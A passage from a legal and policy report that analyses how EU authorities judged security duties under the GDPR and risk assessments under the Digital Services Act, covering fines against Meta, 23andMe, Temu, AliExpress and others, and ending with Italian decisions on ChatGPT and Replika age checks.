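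No outsider obtained the passwords, but the DPC still found that Meta had infringed Articles 5(1)(f) and 32, because anyone who can read a password can misuse it. It also found that Meta had infringed Article 33 by failing to notify the DPC in time and to document the breach properly. The case confirms that an authority can punish inadequate security even without an attack. The DPC needed little discussion of the state of the art because scrambling stored passwords is such a basic control.

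The DPC based the larger fine, €251 million in December 2024, on Articles 25 and 33 rather than Article 32. A flaw in a Facebook video upload function allowed it to generate digital keys to other people's accounts. For two weeks in September 2018, attackers used the flaw to get into about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. The DPC imposed €240 million under Article 25 because Meta had failed to build data protection into the design of the function and to limit processing by default to the data each purpose required. The other €11 million was for an incomplete notification and poor records of the breach under Article 33. Meta responded that it had fixed the flaw as soon as it identified it and had informed users and the DPC.

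The Meta decision applied Article 25, which covers design, so the authority could ask why the upload tool was able to produce a key to somebody else's account, rather than how quickly the company noticed the theft. The decision is therefore a strong precedent for reviewing design, but a poor guide to how much monitoring or patching Article 32 requires. British Airways had argued that Article 25 merely duplicated Article 32 in a case like its own. The ICO disagreed, but left the point out of its findings.

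### 23andMe before two authorities

In 2023 an attacker used passwords stolen from other websites to enter accounts at 23andMe, an American genetic testing company. According to the ICO, the attack lasted from April to September and affected 155,592 people in the UK. Both the ICO and Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, held that passwords alone were not enough to protect the accounts. The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million in 2025, and the AEPD later fined it €2.4 million, although far fewer people in Spain were affected. The two authorities reached these similar sums in different ways, according to a comparison published by Mondaq.

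| Question | ICO (UK) | AEPD (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About 150 paragraphs of factual findings | Mainly 23andMe's own notifications and one request for information |
| Earlier warnings | 23andMe dismissed specific signs of an attack | 23andMe's annual report showed that it knew about cyber risk |
| Late notification | Accepted the company's explanation | Separate fine of €400,000 |
| Turnover used | The lower figure after the company's US bankruptcy filing | The figure from before the filing |

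23andMe said it had notified late because it first wanted to identify the people affected. The AEPD saw this as a lack of diligence, because a company can notify an authority first and add details later. The ICO neither treated the delay as a separate infringement nor increased the fine for it. It reduced the fine from its original figure of £4.49 million because the company's finances had collapsed.

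The ICO's evidence on warnings is much stronger than mentions of cyber risk in a company's annual report. If a company receives a sign of a particular attack and dismisses it, an authority can examine that decision. A mention of cyber risk in an annual report shows only that the company knew such attacks happen, as almost every large business does. If authorities gave such statements much weight, companies might write vaguer reports without improving their security.

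### Decisions from 2026

France's CNIL fined the Hôpital privé de la Loire, a private hospital, €500,000 on 21 July 2026. In June 2025, an intruder had used a doctor's login to copy data on 524,867 patients and 202,246 people whom patients had named as trusted contacts. Mondaq reports that the hospital let staff reach patient records remotely without multi-factor authentication or a VPN, an encrypted connection to the hospital's network. One doctor's account could also open every patient's file, although the CNIL expects medical staff to see only the files of patients they treat. The theft went undetected for several days.

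The hospital told the patients about the breach but not their trusted contacts, so the CNIL also found that it had infringed Article 34, the duty to inform people whose data are at high risk. It gave the hospital three to fifteen months, depending on the problem, to make corrections, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. Strict limits on access can be dangerous in medicine, because emergency doctors may need the file of a patient they have never met. A common solution is to let staff open such a file in an emergency and have someone review each use afterwards.

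In Italy, attackers posing as technical support contacted staff at two shops selling Wind Tre mobile contracts and persuaded them to allow remote access to their devices. The attackers obtained data on more than 365,000 customers, including payment details for 41,359. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures* reports that the Italian authority fined the company €1,715,600 in a decision of 14 May 2026. Beyond the employees' mistake, the authority found that Wind Tre had protected digital certificates and passwords poorly, and that its systems let the attackers send a large number of requests for customer records.

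The authority gave Wind Tre credit for prompt notification, cooperation and corrective measures. It also ordered the company to rotate shop passwords periodically, an outdated practice that the NIS2 implementing regulation also requires.

The Swedish company Miljödata supplies software that municipalities and businesses use to manage sick leave and rehabilitation. Attackers entered its systems on 20 August 2025 and moved between servers unnoticed for three days before they encrypted several of them. The company estimated that the attack affected 2.2 million people, and the attackers later published some of the data. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a review that November after complaints from people whose data had leaked (IMY, 2025). In September 2026 it fined Miljödata 1.8 million kronor, roughly €170,000.

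*Swedish regulator fines Miljödata SEK 1.8 million over security shortcomings* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the weakness was in a support component for a firewall product. Miljödata had installed it only a week earlier, but the version was old and contained a critical flaw that the supplier had described on its website for more than a year. Miljödata answered that it had never expressly approved that version and had no reason to expect an outdated release of an expensive product from a reputable supplier. A company that installs software on a server with health data can reasonably be expected to check the version number against the supplier's own warnings, which takes little time, even if many customers would make the same assumption as Miljödata.

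Miljödata had two-factor authentication on its internal services, separate accounts for different roles and an intrusion detection tool. The attacker got past all of them. IMY objected that the company's monitoring was mainly designed to detect poor performance and outages rather than suspicious behaviour. Three days is short compared with 75 days at British Airways or four years at Starwood, so the decision suggests that companies with sensitive data need to detect intruders in close to real time.

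IMY made a similar criticism of Sportadmin, another Swedish software company, which it fined 6 million kronor after a breach in January 2025. According to the EDPB's *Swedish SA*, Sportadmin had long known about some of its weaknesses and had worked on them, but not enough in IMY's view.

### The failings that recur

| Failing | Examples |
|---|---|
| Missing multi-factor authentication | British Airways left 13 remote applications without it; 23andMe relied on passwords alone; the Loire hospital did not require it for remote access |
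| More access than users need | A British Airways contractor's login led to administrator tools; one doctor's login opened every file at the Loire hospital; Marriott did not limit which programs could run on critical systems |
| Poor monitoring | British Airways, Marriott, Miljödata, Sportadmin and the Loire hospital could not detect intruders quickly enough |
| Missed patches and weak testing | Miljödata installed a component with a known flaw; Wind Tre's security assessments missed vulnerabilities; British Airways' code reviews missed the recording of card details |
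| Ignored warnings | 23andMe dismissed signs of an attack; Sportadmin did too little about weaknesses it knew of |
| Readable or poorly protected secrets | British Airways kept an administrator's password in plain text; Meta stored users' passwords in plain text; Wind Tre did not properly protect digital keys |

Poor monitoring is the most common failing in these cases, partly because an intruder caught within minutes rarely copies enough data to attract a large fine. Simple failure to install an update is less common than its prominence in security advice would suggest, and Miljödata is the only clear example here. These cases are too few to show how common each failing is among companies in general.

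The table also shows why authorities have seldom had to argue about the state of the art. Multi-factor authentication, scrambled passwords and restricted access were mature long before these breaches, and some had become generally recognised rules rather than just the best technology available. The companies mostly disputed whether they had needed a measure in a particular place, not whether the measure existed. In these cases, no authority had to decide whether a company should have bought a new, expensive control whose value was still uncertain.

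### Do authorities judge with hindsight?

An authority that knows how an attacker got in may find the weakness more obvious than it was before the attack. British Airways had multi-factor authentication on about 95% of the applications on its gateway. An inspector who visited in May 2018 might have praised that figure, but after the attack, attention turned to the other 5%. The airline accused the ICO of applying an unduly high standard with the benefit of hindsight.

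The ICO accepted that it must not reason purely from hindsight. It said it should consider the risks the company knew of or could reasonably have foreseen, and the measures the company could and should have had in place. It also said, as the CJEU did three years later, that a breach does not by itself prove a violation. The important question is whether the ICO applied these rules to the facts.

An auditor could have criticised British Airways over the login and the administrator's password before the attackers stole any card numbers. Its policy of October 2017 already required multi-factor authentication for all remote access, and the airline had no risk assessment that might have justified an exception for this login. Published guidance had also warned against plain-text passwords before the attack. The ICO was less careful about the dates of some of its other evidence. It cited a list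 of common Citrix weaknesses published in April 2019, seven months after the attack ended, though it also cited Citrix's advice from 2016.

The ICO's overall reasoning is more vulnerable. It wrote that the failure was shown by the fact that appropriate measures could have prevented or limited each step of the attack. Investigators can say this of almost any completed attack, because they can look for a control to match each step. The ICO partly corrected for this by adding that British Airways did not have to adopt every measure on the list, and that the failures were especially serious when taken together. It decided against convening a panel of technical advisers, although British Airways argued for one. Having experts assess the network without knowing the attacker's route would have been a good test of whether the weaknesses were obvious.

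British Airways also argued that a capable attacker might have found another way in. The ICO replied that this did not matter. That is right for a fine, because a company can breach Article 32 even if better security would not have stopped that attacker. The argument could still succeed against a claim for compensation, which requires the breach to have caused the damage.

The later decisions include two findings that do not depend on what the attackers went on to do. *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, the decision against Sportadmin by the Swedish authority IMY, assessed the company's measures before and at the time of the incident, when Sportadmin already knew of weaknesses. The warning about Miljödata's component was more than a year old when the company installed it.

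The Wind Tre decision is harder to defend on this test, at least as the EDPB summarises it. The Italian authority criticised the company's security assessments for missing vulnerabilities that more thorough checks could have found, but the same is true of almost every vulnerability once somebody has found it. To avoid hindsight, an authority would have to say which checks a company of that size should have carried out and show that they would normally find such a flaw.

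When the ICO explained why multi-factor authentication would have been appropriate, it noted that British Airways had since introduced it for all remote users. The later change shows that the measure was feasible, but not that the airline should have seen the need for it earlier. US federal courts generally refuse to accept repairs made after an incident as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The GDPR has no such rule, although the ICO counted the airline's improvements in its favour when it set the fine.

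## Judging risk assessments and mitigation under the Digital Services Act

Most of the GDPR decisions described so far began with an attack, so the authority already knew how the attacker had got past the company's security. Under the DSA, the Commission can begin with the company's own documents and can fine a very large platform for a poor risk assessment without identifying anyone who was harmed.

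### The yearly cycle

A platform must complete its first risk assessment within four months of learning that the Commission has designated it as very large. It must then complete a new one at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Under Article 34, it must consider how its recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees), content moderation, advertising, terms of service and use of data affect each risk. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts. The platform must keep the supporting documents for three years, so the Commission can check what it knew when it wrote the assessment.

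The platform then chooses measures to reduce the risks it found. Under Article 37, it must pay an outside auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with its DSA duties. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and either of the last two must come with recommendations. The platform has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify a refusal and describe an alternative.

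Auditors may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform chooses and pays them, so they have the same reason to be lenient as auditors paid by companies under NIS2. Platforms must publish their assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit, although they may leave out confidential information.

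The Commission selects cases to examine rather than approving each year's assessment. It can then demand documents, question staff, inspect premises, ask for an explanation of an algorithm and pay for its own tests. A positive audit opinion does not bind it. Outside evidence matters because platforms tend to overlook their own risks. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports on the second annual risk review by the European Board for Digital Services, through which the national DSA authorities advise the Commission. The Board found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed.

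### Temu's risk assessment

The Commission designated Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, in May 2024. It asked the company for information on 28 June and 11 October and opened proceedings on 31 October, the month of Temu's first assessment. On 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million. The decision concerned only the duty to assess risk, so the Commission did not have to decide whether Temu's measures against illegal products were good enough. In July 2025 it had suggested that the poor assessment might have led to poor measures, as Euro2day's *Κομισιόν* reported.

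The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of specific evidence about its own marketplace, such as public reports and product tests. It seriously underestimated how often European customers were likely to come across illegal products. It also did not properly examine how its recommender systems, or the influencers who promoted products for it, could spread illegal products.

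To measure the risk itself, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu as a mystery shopper. A "very high percentage" of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also pointed to high rates of non-compliance in the categories tested.

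These tests cannot establish what share of all products on Temu is illegal. Chargers and baby toys are what a safety inspector would check first, and a sample of T-shirts would probably have given a lower figure. The Commission's announcement gives no percentages or sample sizes, so an outsider cannot tell how inaccurate Temu's estimate was. But the tests are good evidence on the narrower question of whether Temu investigated the risks adequately, because it could have bought and tested a few hundred chargers before writing its assessment. The finding therefore depends less on hindsight than would a complaint that a company overlooked one flaw among thousands.

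Temu called the fine disproportionate. According to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*, it said that the case concerned its first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems. Later improvements are a reason for a lower fine or a lighter remedy, but they cannot make an assessment from 2024 adequate. The Commission had also considered an interim assessment from 2025, not only Temu's first one. It was still investigating Temu's allegedly addictive design, the transparency of its recommendations and researchers' access to its data (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

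### AliExpress: a poor assessment and poor measures

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million for failing both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal products. It was the largest DSA fine up to then. The findings in this table come from The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*.

| Subject | Failure to assess the risk (Article 34) | Failure to reduce the risk (Article 35) |
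|---|---|---|
| Staff | AliExpress did not properly assess whether it had enough moderators | It had too few people to check product categories and brand authorisations |
| Detection | Its only quantitative indicator did not properly measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or returning | Many illegal products stayed online for weeks even after it had detected them |
| Recommendations and advertising | It did not adequately assess how its own systems spread illegal products | No separate finding |
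| Penalties for sellers | No separate finding | Shops could keep trading after it had penalised them |
| Checks that sellers could evade | No separate finding | Sellers could avoid checks by listing a product in the wrong category, or get round the system meant to stop counterfeits |

To illustrate the point about staff with invented numbers, suppose a marketplace's software flags 500,000 suspicious listings a day and its 200 moderators can each check 400. Together they can check 80,000, or 16%. The assessment may truthfully say that trained people review suspicious listings, even though they never see most of them. The Commission expects the assessment to compare the moderators' capacity with the number of flagged listings. A commentary on Mondaq concludes that the ratio of moderators to workload has become a question of compliance instead of business judgement.

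The metric had a similar weakness. A marketplace that counts only removals can report 1,000 successes for deleting 1,000 counterfeit watches, even if the sellers relist 900 of them the next day with a new photograph. Customers are then almost as likely to buy a fake as before. The Commission's tests showed that a large volume of illegal products kept circulating on AliExpress despite its moderation, and that the site had recommended or advertised many of them before effectively removing them.

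To judge mitigation, the Commission looked at what happened after a rule or control took effect. AliExpress had a penalty policy, but shops it punished stayed open. The platform also checked some product categories more strictly than others, and according to insider.gr's *Πρόστιμο 550 εκατ. ευρώ στην AliExpress από Κομισιόν*, dishonest traders chose the wrong category to benefit from looser requirements. A marketplace can expect a seller of banned cosmetics to lie about the product, so a check that relies on the seller's honesty will mostly catch people who made a mistake.

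AliExpress, which had 193 million European users in 2025, told Jahangir that the decision was disproportionate and ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements. It may well have spent a great deal on safety, but the objection about staff still stands because the Commission compared the resources with the workload. The Dutch regulator ACM said that AliExpress had taken no appropriate measures after the Commission's preliminary findings of June 2025. That is harsh, since the company made a series of binding commitments on some related problems that same month.

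AliExpress told DW that it planned to appeal, but confirmation that it did so is hard to find. It had until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan, whose contents are not public. If it met the deadline, the Commission should decide on the plan by about 20 December.

### Commitments before a decision

Binding commitments can settle one part of a case while the rest continues. The Commission accepted a set from AliExpress on 18 June 2025, and on the same day it issued the preliminary findings that later led to the fine. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) describes promises on several subjects:

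- AliExpress would use outside specialists to help find "hidden links", fake listings through which traders sell illegal goods, usually counterfeits.
- It would verify sellers of food supplements and their health claims more thoroughly.
- It would let people without an account report illegal products and appeal against moderation decisions.
- It would label advertisements, let users choose how far it personalises recommendations, and give researchers access to public data.

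The commitments last five years. An independent monitoring trustee reports to the Commission on how AliExpress carries them out, first in November 2025, then after the first and second years, and whenever it notices an anomaly. Breaking a commitment is itself a breach of the DSA, so the Commission would not have to prove that the original practice was unlawful. The Commission can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or if AliExpress gave it incomplete or misleading information.

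Jahangir writes that the Commission found these commitments to lack measurable targets and external verification. The criticism about verification is hard to reconcile with the trustee and the outside specialists. The criticism about targets is more plausible, because AliExpress promised "more robust" seller checks without specifying how many false identities may still get through. The trustee can confirm that AliExpress introduced the checks, but may struggle to say whether it did enough.

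TikTok Lite, a version of the video app, led to a much simpler settlement. In April 2024 TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, especially the risk of addiction among children. It also threatened to order the programme's suspension, and TikTok suspended it two days later. That August the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one.

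The Commission could object that TikTok had launched the programme before assessing its risks, when Article 34 requires platforms to assess features with a critical impact before launch. It did not have to show that any child had become addicted. The remedy was also easy to monitor, since anyone can see whether the programme has returned.

Commitments can change a service within months, but they do little to clarify the law. The Commission makes no final finding, so it does not have to explain in detail what an adequate assessment would have contained. Other platforms learn which practices worry the Commission, but have to guess how much less than the commitments would have been acceptable.

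### Action plans after a decision

When the Commission finds that a very large platform has breached its duties on systemic risk, Article 75 requires the company to submit an action plan. The Board has one month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough and set a deadline for implementing it. The plan must include an independent audit of the changes. A company that does not comply may have to pay a further penalty for each day of delay.

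Temu submitted its plan in August 2026. ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu para frenar la venta de productos* (2026) reports that on 24 September the Board called the measures "partially adequate" and said that the plan lacked detail. The Commission still accepted the plan as submitted on 26 October, with additional instructions for carrying it out. Temu has four months to implement it and must produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. The external audit is due within four months of implementation, possibly as late as June 2027, more than a year after the fine.

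All five measures in the plan concern analysis. Temu will assess the risks of its own marketplace, use reliable metrics to judge its safeguards, study the limits of its moderation, examine its recommender systems and investigate how sellers manipulate the site. None of them directly requires Temu to remove a dangerous charger, because the decision concerned only the assessment. A better assessment would still make inaction harder, because Temu would have to act on whatever it found. *Kommission akzeptiert Temus DSA-Aktionsplan* notes that the Commission named neither the metrics nor any interim targets, so outsiders cannot yet judge how demanding the plan is.

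X, the social network that the Commission fined in December 2025 over transparency and deceptive design, went through the same procedure. Jahangir reports that the Board thought some of X's proposed measures were insufficient, and that the Commission accepted the plan after X clarified it. In both cases the Commission settled for a plan that its advisers had doubted. It may have judged that an imperfect plan in force was better than several more months of argument. The independent audits will provide some evidence on whether that was right.

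### TikTok's design and Meta's scam advertisements

The Temu and AliExpress decisions concerned illegal goods, which a laboratory can test. The Commission has also issued preliminary findings on harms that are harder to measure. On 6 February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok had breached the DSA through the addictive design of its app, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It considered that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental health, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children use the app at night and how often people open it.

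TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission considered them ineffective because users could easily dismiss the reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the controls. It suggested design changes, such as switching off endless scrolling after a while and introducing real breaks at night. TikTok rejected the findings. It could argue that millions of people enjoy the app without losing control, and that heavy use alone does not prove addiction. The Commission has a good answer on the risk assessment, since TikTok could have studied night-time use whatever the result. It has more to prove on mitigation, where it must show that breaks would work better than reminders without interfering too much with adults who want to keep watching.

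On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It found that millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated content that falsely showed a celebrity getting rich from an investment, and sent people to a fraudulent site that asked for their payment details. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four annual reports, but the risk had stayed largely the same. The Commission concluded that Meta had not learned from experience.

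The Commission also found that Meta had not examined the scammers' tactics closely enough, had not introduced or adapted measures to detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report them. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that the evidence included complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian authorities and Meta's answers. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make it easier to report several scams at once, share warnings with trusted partners such as banks, and give moderators more training and resources.

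Meta replied that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It told the Associated Press, in a story carried by WPXI as *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, that it had also removed 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. The 92% covers only the advertisements that Meta caught, so it would be the same however many Meta missed. It would be more useful to know how many times people saw a scam before its removal, or how much money they lost. The AliExpress decision suggests that the Commission will give little weight to a count of removals.

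The Commission's argument also has a gap, because a risk that stays the same for four years does not prove that the safeguards failed. Criminals may have increased their efforts as Meta strengthened its defences. To show that Meta did too little, the Commission needs to identify available measures that would have reduced the risk further and been worth the burden on legitimate advertisers. Advertiser verification is a strong candidate, but Meta says it already uses some form of it, so the main dispute may be over how widely Meta applies it.

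### Guidelines on elections and minors

The Commission can also explain in advance what it expects. In March 2024 it published guidelines on how very large platforms should reduce risks to elections. They recommend teams that know the local language and politics, links to official information about voting, clear labels on political advertising and AI-generated content, and a review after each election. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that does not follow them must be able to show that its own measures are equally effective.

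Article 28 requires all online platforms open to minors, except those run by the smallest companies, to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on this duty recommend private accounts by default for children and effective age checks for services such as pornography and gambling. They also recommend that platforms turn off features that encourage excessive use by default, including autoplay and some notifications. The Commission uses the guidelines as a benchmark, but following them does not guarantee compliance.

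These guidelines give platforms much more notice of what is expected than a bare duty to take appropriate measures. Like ENISA's guidance on NIS2, they let a company take a different approach if it can defend the choice. Both marketplace fines concerned the sale of illegal products, and on that subject the Commission's most specific explanation of what it expects is in the decisions themselves.

### The tests that follow from the cases

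The Commission has not published a checklist for Articles 34 and 35, but it asked fairly consistent questions in these cases. The TikTok and Meta findings in this table are preliminary, and the companies may still persuade the Commission to change them.

| Duty | Question | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Does the platform use evidence about its own service? | Temu |
| Assessment | Does it realistically estimate how likely and how severe the harm is? | Temu, Meta |
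| Assessment | Does it examine how its own design spreads or worsens the harm? | Temu, AliExpress, TikTok |
| Assessment | Does it examine whether its staff and tools can cope? | AliExpress |
| Assessment | Do its metrics measure the harm that remains? | AliExpress |
| Assessment | Does it study the tactics of people who abuse the service? | Meta |
| Mitigation | Does it enforce its own rules, and quickly enough? | AliExpress |
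| Mitigation | Can people who want to break the rules easily avoid its controls? | AliExpress, Meta |
| Mitigation | Does it provide enough staff for a control to work? | AliExpress |
| Mitigation | Does it change a harmful design instead of leaving users to protect themselves? | TikTok |
| Mitigation | Does it change its measures if the risk persists? | Meta |

The two groups of questions need different evidence. The Commission can judge an assessment by comparing what the platform wrote with what the platform knew or could easily have found out. To judge a mitigation measure, it needs to know what happened on the service, which is why it relied on its own tests for AliExpress. A platform can pass one group and fail the other. For example, a marketplace might describe its counterfeit problem honestly and do nothing about it, or have excellent controls that it chose by luck and cannot explain.

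Meta's four reports became evidence against it because they identified the risk and the risk persisted, so a lawyer might conclude that the next report should be vaguer. The Temu decision reduces this incentive, since the Commission can also fine a platform for underestimating a risk, but only if somebody discovers the underestimate. Chargers are easy to buy and test, but a platform's internal research on teenage users is harder to obtain, so a company that wrote a vague report about mental health might go undetected for longer.

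The Commission has not set numerical thresholds for any of these questions. For example, it has not said how many suspicious listings one moderator may reasonably handle, how many days an illegal product may stay online after detection, or how many unsafe chargers a marketplace can sell and still comply. It has also not published a decision in which it examined a platform's measures against a systemic risk and found them adequate. As under the GDPR, the cases identify measures that are clearly too weak but leave the borderline unclear.

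### Objections to the Commission's approach

Platforms complain that they cannot know in advance what the DSA requires. After the AliExpress fine, China's commerce ministry urged the EU to stop exploiting "the ambiguity of legal provisions" to abuse its discretion, according to Global Times' *China firmly supports Chinese enterprises in using legal weapons to safeguard rights* (2026). The Commission can reply that neither AliExpress nor Temu was a borderline case. It was clear without detailed guidance that a penalised shop should not keep trading as before, and that Temu's risk assessment should contain evidence about its own marketplace.

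The Commission can also reply that preliminary findings tell a company what is wrong before any fine, but the AliExpress fine covers time before the company had a detailed explanation of its failings. AliExpress received its preliminary findings in June 2025, and the Commission treated the breach as lasting at least until that month. The Commission partly conceded the point: Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that it counted the newness of the DSA as a mitigating factor. A platform designated today has two marketplace decisions to learn from and could not expect the same leniency.

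Critics can also object that much of the evidence is not public. A company under investigation may examine the Commission's file, and a court can check the evidence if the company appeals. The DSA also requires the Commission to publish the main content of its decisions, while protecting business secrets. These rules protect the company reasonably well, but researchers, competitors and consumers cannot test the Commission's conclusion or apply its method to another marketplace from phrases like "a very high percentage". Publishing the sample sizes and failure rates from mystery shopping would reveal few business secrets.

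The most serious worry about the DSA is that it may lead platforms to delete lawful speech. A company that risks a fine for leaving too much online, but rarely for removing too much, has an obvious reason to delete when in doubt. Donald Trump called the X fine "censorship", and Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports that the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's challenge. The fines so far give this criticism little support. They concern dangerous products, counterfeits, misleading account badges and a lack of transparency, and none punished a platform for leaving lawful opinions online. The TikTok findings concern how the app delivers videos, regardless of their content.

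The risk would be greater in a case about elections or "civic discourse", which the DSA also lists among systemic risks. No laboratory test can show that a political post is misleading, and a metric that rewards removals would also reward removing lawful posts. The DSA offers some protection against this, because it bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post and makes platforms consider how their measures affect free expression. Some remedies, such as AliExpress's promise to make appeals easier, also protect people whose content a platform removes. Whether these protections are strong enough will depend on the first decision about political content, because the Commission will then have to explain what it would have accepted from a platform that chose to remove less.

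The Commission has also been accused of political bias. By early December 2026 it had issued three DSA fines, one against an American company and two against Chinese ones. China's commerce ministry called the AliExpress fine discriminatory, and the US Justice Department accused the Commission of overreach in the X case. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that the Commission enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (ETV Bharat, *EU Vows To Defend Its Stand Against X*, 2026). Complaints from both governments do not prove him right, since the Commission could be unfair to both.

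Three fines are too few to establish a pattern of targeting foreign companies, and most of the largest services in Europe are foreign. Peers notes that the list of very large platforms also includes European companies such as Zalando and Booking.com. But the Commission is a political institution that chooses its own cases and negotiates trade with the governments of companies it investigates. It could address the suspicion of bias by applying the method it used against Temu to European and American marketplaces, buying the same kinds of chargers and toys and publishing all the results.

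## Judging the safeguards of generative AI services

Since 2023, authorities have applied the same open-ended duties to chatbots and image generators. These services generate new output for each request and sometimes produce what their developers tried to prevent. Most of the cases arose under the GDPR, because developers train models on personal data and users enter more of it.

### Italy and ChatGPT

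On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press. Ten days after the bug, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not explain how it used people's data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, gave out false information and did not check users' ages.

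The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI, sets out the nine conditions on which the Garante had suspended the restriction in April 2023. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, show it to users before they registered, and let people object to the use of their data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante accepted that the technology of the time might not allow OpenAI to correct a false statement about someone, and in that case required it to delete the person's data instead.

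Two conditions required OpenAI first to ask users their age and then, by 30 September 2023, to introduce age verification that would exclude children under 13, and older minors without parental permission. OpenAI chose the company Yoti, which can inspect an identity document or estimate a person's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years. An estimate with that margin can easily take a 12-year-old for 14, so it filters out young children much more reliably than children close to 13.

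The Garante announced a fine of €15 million in December 2024.

| Subject | What the Garante found | Part of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | OpenAI had not documented a legal basis before launch, did not properly inform people, and had no age checks | €9 million |
| Information campaign | OpenAI ran a brief campaign without agreeing it with the Garante | €5.68 million |
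| Notification of the bug | OpenAI told only the Irish authority, although 440 Italian users were potentially affected | €320,000 |

The Garante's reasoning on age checks is the closest to the duties in this report, because it applied Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR, which require appropriate measures. OpenAI's own terms required users aged 13 to 18 to have a parent's permission, but anybody could register without being asked their age. OpenAI pointed out that Europe had no agreed standard for verifying age. The Garante answered that the lack of a certain and absolute method did not excuse a company for taking no measures at all. The Garante had a strong case, since even asking for a date of birth would have been better than no check.

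OpenAI also argued that it was a small research organisation and had not expected ChatGPT to succeed. The Garante replied that a company must have the resources its activity requires, and must comply with the GDPR before it starts processing data, not once a product becomes popular. OpenAI dated the first drafts of both its risk assessment and its analysis of the legal basis for training to 24 February 2023, almost three months after it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

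The Garante left Ireland to decide whether a company's "legitimate interests" can justify training on public data, and to resolve the dispute over false output. It also did not decide whether OpenAI's security had been adequate before the bug. The order at the end of the decision lists Article 32, the security duty, but this was probably a slip, because the reasoning concerns only Article 33, on notification.

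### The Rome court's judgment

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision on OpenAI on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had adopted it. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had opened its case before the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's establishment in the EU in February 2024, but did not decide it until that November.

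The Garante argued that this rule covers only continuing infringements, and that the infringements for which it fined OpenAI had ended before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. The distinction would also force a court to analyse the infringements before it knew whether the authority had the power to punish them. Other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

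PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports the view of the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but that was the day after the ruling, and the full reasons, which appeared in May, do not support the description. The Garante's reasoning on age checks therefore has no legal force, but no court has rejected it. Another authority could adopt the argument, and OpenAI could contest it from the beginning.

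### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante's fine against Luka, the American company behind the "virtual friend" Replika, raised a similar issue. In February 2023 the Garante restricted the app, which asked new users for little more than a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block even those who said they were children. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no mechanism to do so, had not properly identified a legal basis and had an inadequate privacy policy. The Garante also found the age checks Luka had since introduced deficient, so it judged how well a safeguard worked as well as whether one existed.

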